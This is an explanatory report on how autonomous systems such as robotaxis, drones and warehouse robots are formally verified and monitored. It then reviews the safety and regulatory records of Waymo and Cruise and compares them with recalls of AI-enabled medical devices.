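Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, so that engineers can verify each layer with methods suited to it. The table applies their framework to a driverless car that finds a fallen tree in its lane.

| Layer | What it does | In the example | Suitable verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | controls movement in response to sensor readings | brakes and steers smoothly | simulation, testing, proofs that the control is stable, monitoring in use |
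| Rules | applies written rules in normal situations | stays on its own side of the road | model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, testing, monitoring in use |
| Principles | decides when an unusual situation justifies breaking a rule | uses the other lane if it is clear | model checking of explicit reasoning, still at the research stage |

Model checking suits the rules layer because it can explore every combination of conditions and, when it finds a violation, show the steps that led to it. Theorem proving, in which an engineer constructs a mathematical proof and a computer checks it, can handle larger systems but takes more skill. The results of both methods are only as reliable as the description of the system and its requirements. Static analysis looks for common faults in the code without running it, but cannot show whether the code does what its developer intended.

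Not every machine needs all the layers. A robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch itself off when something unexpected happens. A delivery drone may need a principles layer, because if it is about to crash, it may have to leave its permitted area to avoid hitting a crowd.

Fisher and colleagues want the upper layers to represent the system's goals and beliefs explicitly, so that investigators can find out why it did something. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit on record, or because its software has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The two cases need different remedies, and investigators can't tell them apart from the car's speed alone.

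The framework helps least with perception. The upper layers apply their rules to the output of a trained detector in the reactions layer, so engineers can prove that the car gives way to every pedestrian it detects, but it may still fail to detect some. The framework also assumes that developers can separate the layers. They cannot do this when a single trained model turns camera images directly into steering commands, so they would have to add a separate rules layer to check the model's output.

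### What a human licence can teach

If software replaces a pilot or driver, human licensing tests are an obvious source of requirements. Fisher and colleagues suggest examining what the licensing test covers, what it assumes about people without testing it, which laws apply and when someone may justifiably break them, and how the controls were designed for human use.

Suppose engineers want to replace a drone's remote pilot with software. If the pilot must show that they can land in a crosswind, the engineers test the software's crosswind landings in simulation. A pilot must also know which airspace is closed, so the engineers create scenarios in which closed airspace lies across the shortest route. A written exam would be useless, because software can store every rule without being able to apply any of them. If the software will only fly at cruising height, the engineers can leave out the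 landing requirements.

The comparison with human driving tests fails mainly because those tests are short. An examiner who watches someone drive for 40 minutes can assume a great deal about how that person will behave elsewhere. For example, a learner who stops for adults can be expected to stop for a child in a costume. A trained network that passes the same test may not stop for that child, and every car with that network will fail in the same way.

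Licence tests also leave out things that people notice without being told, but software needs them as explicit requirements. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, and there may be no sensor that can check this. Fisher and colleagues mention a real case in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated warnings. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

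People also keep their licences as they gain experience, because experience usually makes them better drivers. But retraining a network can make it worse at something it used to do well, so a pass for one version is weak evidence that the next would pass. The licence is therefore a good starting list of requirements, but a poor guide to how much evidence each requirement needs.

### From a traffic rule to logic

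Software can check a rule automatically only if someone has written it precisely. Consider the rule in most of the United States that a car may turn right at a red light after stopping, if the way is clear and no sign forbids the turn. In temporal logic, which describes how things may change over time, it becomes

G ((E ∧ R) → (T ∧ S ∧ C ∧ P))

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". The letters stand for these statements:

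- E: the car is entering the junction.
- R: its traffic light is red.
- T: it is turning right.
- S: it has stopped since it arrived at the line.
- C: the way is clear.
- P: local law permits the turn here.

Defining the letters is most of the work. An engineer might define S as a speed below 0.1 metres a second for at least one second, within two metres of the line. Under that definition, a car that slows to 0.4 metres a second and rolls on breaks the rule. If the traffic code doesn't specify one second or two metres, the engineer has interpreted the law, and a regulator should be able to see and question that interpretation.

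A car that waits at the light forever also satisfies the formula. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about air traffic control, where software could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Engineers therefore need a second requirement, for instance that the car moves off within a few seconds once its light is green and the way is clear.

With both requirements written down, engineers can model-check the decision software. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier work that verified a drone's decision software against some of the rules of the air. Engineers can also check the formula against thousands of simulated drives, or while the car is on the road. In simulation, the checking program has access to the true colour of the light. On the road it has only the car's sensor data, so if the camera misreads red as green, the program will record the turn as legal.

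### Keeping a robot away from people

Farrell and colleagues' human-robot case follows a published safety formula all the way to a working monitor. ARIAC is a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which teams program robots to collect parts in a simulated warehouse. In the 2020 edition, a team's robot could hit a simulated worker and still get the highest score. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, added a monitor based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. It gives the minimum distance between a robot and a person as

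d = h(t₁ + t₂) + r·t₁ + B + δ

Here h is the person's speed and r the robot's, t₁ is the time the sensing system takes to react, and t₂ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, and δ is an extra allowance for how far a person may reach into the danger zone before the protection acts. The researchers set t₁ to 1 second, t₂ to 1.5 seconds, B to zero and δ to 2.6 metres, so the rule became

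distance ≥ 2.5h + r + 2.6

They wrote this in a runtime monitoring language, and a tool generated the monitor from it. A separate program reported the speeds and the distance 100 times a second. The minimum distance is 7.6 metres when a person is walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot is moving at 1 metre a second. It is 2.6 metres even when neither is moving, which would rule out much close cooperation.

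Zero looks too low for B, unless the 2.6 metres already include the distance the robot travels while slowing down. A robot that slows evenly from 1 metre a second to a standstill in 1.5 seconds travels another 0.75 metres.

When a sample robot was about to hit a worker, the monitor detected the violation and logged an error. It did not stop the robot, so this was a check on behaviour rather than runtime assurance. It needed no access to the teams' code, which would suit an assessor who isn't allowed to see a manufacturer's software. But the monitor received exact positions from the simulator, and a real warehouse would have to measure them. In another of Farrell and colleagues' cases, a robot arm for capturing space debris, monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, but some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

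The ISO rule was easy to translate because it was already a formula, unlike the UN requirement to drive like a competent and careful human.

### One car, several rule sets

Formal rules could also make regional versions easier to manage. In the rule for turning on red, much of the difference between New York City, the rest of the United States and Germany is in P, the local condition for turning. If engineers prove that the decision software obeys the formula for any value of P, the proof covers all three places. They still need to check that the car uses the right definition of P and reads the signs correctly, and that S and C mean the same thing under each law.

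The same formula could be the separate check that stops a single trained model from turning on red in Germany. A monitor would make the car wait wherever P is false. This is runtime assurance with a traffic rule as the limit, and it works well here because waiting at a red light is nearly always safe.

Exceptions to the rules are harder to transfer. Fisher and colleagues noted in 2020 that German law did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because doing so could endanger someone else. A principles layer that permits speeding in an emergency might therefore be acceptable in one country and illegal in another. Each country's authority would have to decide which rules the car may break and when, and few traffic codes specify this precisely enough for an engineer to encode.

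## What does the record of deployed systems show?

Some autonomous systems have carried the public for years under incomplete rules. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the fullest record. No federal standard covers its driving software, so it needed permits only in the states that require them.

### Crashes on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. In Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. These figures include any crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

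The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same types of road in the same areas, mainly Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo starts from police crash records and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about.

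The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles crashes at the same rate as those drivers, but its rate would look twice as bad compared with one crash in 200 miles.

| Outcome | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
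|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are derived from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals are calculated from those counts and account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

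The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. At the time, companies had to report almost any contact, even a scrape on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents, kept 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

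Teoh and colleagues calculated that Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

The two studies differ much more on individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The lower estimate covers the whole urban area, gives no extra weight to busy districts and does not correct for unreported crashes. Against that benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in the city would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes injuries that were never reported to the police. Both benchmarks therefore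 show a benefit in San Francisco, but its size is quite uncertain.

Injuries fell partly because some Waymo cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody on board. Empty cars probably don't account for most of the fall, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell just as much as injuries did.

The average driver may not be the right comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Neither study can show that Waymo meets the UN's standard of a competent and careful human driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash.

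Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. Any frequently updated fleet has this problem. The pooled result describes a series of products, with more weight on recent ones because the fleet has grown.

### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful statistical test. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had been in three, the 95% confidence interval would run from 90% fewer than human drivers to 47% more, so even a rate half that of human drivers could be due to chance.

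Waymo's distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not to blame, but a count that ignores fault has to include this death, just as the figures for human drivers include deaths in crashes that someone else caused.

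### The freeway closures

Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

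Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describe the defect and offer a free remedy, which doesn't have to involve bringing the car in. Private owners get a letter and often a software update over the air. Waymo owns its cars, so it can install the update itself. NHTSA publishes the report but doesn't normally test the remedy beforehand, although it can investigate if the remedy seems inadequate.

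Waymo's June update was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem recurred, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

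Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in other states. To return to California's freeways, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California had allowed driverless freeway service before receiving that proof.

About a week after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The table also includes two earlier recalls, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

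| Report | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | cars that had stopped for a school bus set off before its lights or stop arm allowed | new software, already in every affected car |
| May 2026 | on faster roads, cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane | tighter weather limits and new maps at first, with a final remedy to follow |
| July 2026 | cars entered freeway construction zones | new software by 29 June |
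| November 2026 | cars entered closed freeway lanes | no freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026 | cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | new software, installed before Waymo filed the recall |

Two of the five recalls, those for flooded lanes and closed freeway lanes, began without a permanent repair. Waymo instead narrowed the operational design domain, a sensible emergency measure because it works at once and doesn't depend on new software being right. NHTSA accepted the interim measures for flooded roads but told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

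A recall is poor evidence that a defect has been fixed. By early December 2025, Austin's school district had counted about 20 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo's cars, some of them after the company had updated the software. The district could check the repair because its buses carry cameras, but few other outsiders have their own recordings.

### Hazards without crashes

None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision, so even a complete count of crashes would not have included them. According to thevergetoday's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, federal data also rarely include delays to emergency services, such as when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still create dangers that crash statistics miss.

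The case for the ban is that a remedy for much the same defect had failed within about four months, every car in the fleet could share the flaw, and the people at risk were working on foot. Like the pedestrians in Eriksson's criticism of testing on public roads, they had not chosen the risk. Waymo could fairly answer that people drive into closed lanes too. Nobody can say whether its cars are worse, because there is no good count of how often people do this, but the case for the ban doesn't depend on that comparison.

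The DMV acted two days after the three incidents of 9 November, which is fast for a regulator, but seven months after the first incidents in Phoenix and almost six months after the first group in California. Waymo's internal safety committee had spotted the earlier incidents and restricted driving on its own initiative both times. The company's monitoring therefore worked reasonably well, and the weak point was deciding that the cars were ready to return.

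### What Cruise did not tell regulators

A crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how much oversight can depend on what a company discloses. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

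Cruise had video of all of this and met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full recording about ten days later and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that the employees had not mentioned the dragging.

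Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report. It recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The regulators could end Cruise's driverless service in a day, but they had little independent information, and the best evidence was on the company's own computers. Federal crash reports rely on the company's written account, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read. They counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a rate because federal rules don't require companies to report mileage.

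*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, because mileage data are missing. This can show, for example, whether collisions at junctions make up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes too often.

Reporting rules have changed since 2023, though not all in the same direction. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to file extra reports. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV, which gives the agency a record that starts with a police officer instead of the company.

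NHTSA relaxed federal reporting requirements on 16 June 2025 by introducing damage thresholds similar to those for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because they judged 78% of the incidents in their sample too minor for a reasonable person to report, and sorting them by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. However, regulators will no longer see the minor collisions that could reveal a gradual decline across software updates. It might be better to still require minor reports, in a standard format and with the miles driven, so that software could sort them.

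In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. By June 2026, Waymo alone had driven more than five times as far as in the period IIHS studied.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices make a useful comparison because the FDA reviews most AI-enabled devices before sale, whereas no federal agency reviews driving software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

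About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share among all devices that went through similar FDA review. This may be partly because many of the 950 devices had been on sale for only a year or two, so any recall had to come early. But the early recalls also suggest that reviewers missed some faults that were already present at authorisation.

In one study of medical devices that use AI, recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test of their performance on patients or patient data. Devices that reach the market by comparison with an existing one often need no clinical trial. This doesn't establish that validation would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways, and some of the recalls may have concerned parts other than the AI.

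Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investor pressure to launch early could explain this, but so could the number of units sold, since thousands of hospitals using a device will find more of its faults than a few will.

Recalls count the defects that somebody found and reported, so a recall rate of 6.3% doesn't mean that 6.3% of the devices were dangerous or that the rest were safe. A patient monitor that slowly loses sensitivity may never be recalled, because nobody notices. Waymo's fleet, by contrast, had five recalls in a year but far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. Better monitoring can even increase the number of recalls, because it finds more defects. To learn whether AI-enabled devices are safe, researchers would need a measure like Waymo's crash rate, which the recall records don't contain.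 One such measure would compare the number of missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients when doctors use the device and when they work without it.

### The products and the rules

These records support firmer conclusions about some products than about the rules under which they were deployed. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. That result doesn't extend to freeways, other companies, or snow, which is rare in those cities.

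The rules left a great deal to the companies, and Waymo has so far used that freedom better than Cruise did. Both held the same types of permit from the same Californian agencies, in the same city and at the same time, so self-certification and state permits do not explain Waymo's result. The rules allowed both companies onto the streets without a test that would have shown how either car would behave with a person trapped underneath it.

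The records provide more information about how authorities respond after something has gone wrong. California stopped Cruise within about two weeks of receiving the full video and restricted Waymo within two days of the last construction-zone incidents. Both decisions show the value of a permit that an authority can narrow quickly. But in both cases the authority had not checked beforehand whether the software could handle the situation that led to the restriction, and nobody outside Waymo had to confirm that the June remedy worked before the cars returned to freeways. An independent test with cones and closed ramps would have been cheap and might have exposed the remaining fault. The record in medicine suggests that prior review is no guarantee either, at least when it doesn't require evidence from patients.

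These records cannot establish what would have happened under different rules. If California had required Waymo to pass an independent test of how its cars handled roadworks before allowing freeway rides, the test might have prevented the incidents of 2026, or Waymo might have passed it and then failed at a closure with a different layout of cones. If the state had kept all driverless cars off the streets until the UN rules were ready, the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged. But by Waymo's figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles, there would have been about 600 more injury crashes if human drivers had covered the same miles, though some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Systems that authorities refused or companies abandoned have no record on the road, so the data omit both the harm that strict rules prevented and the benefit they delayed.
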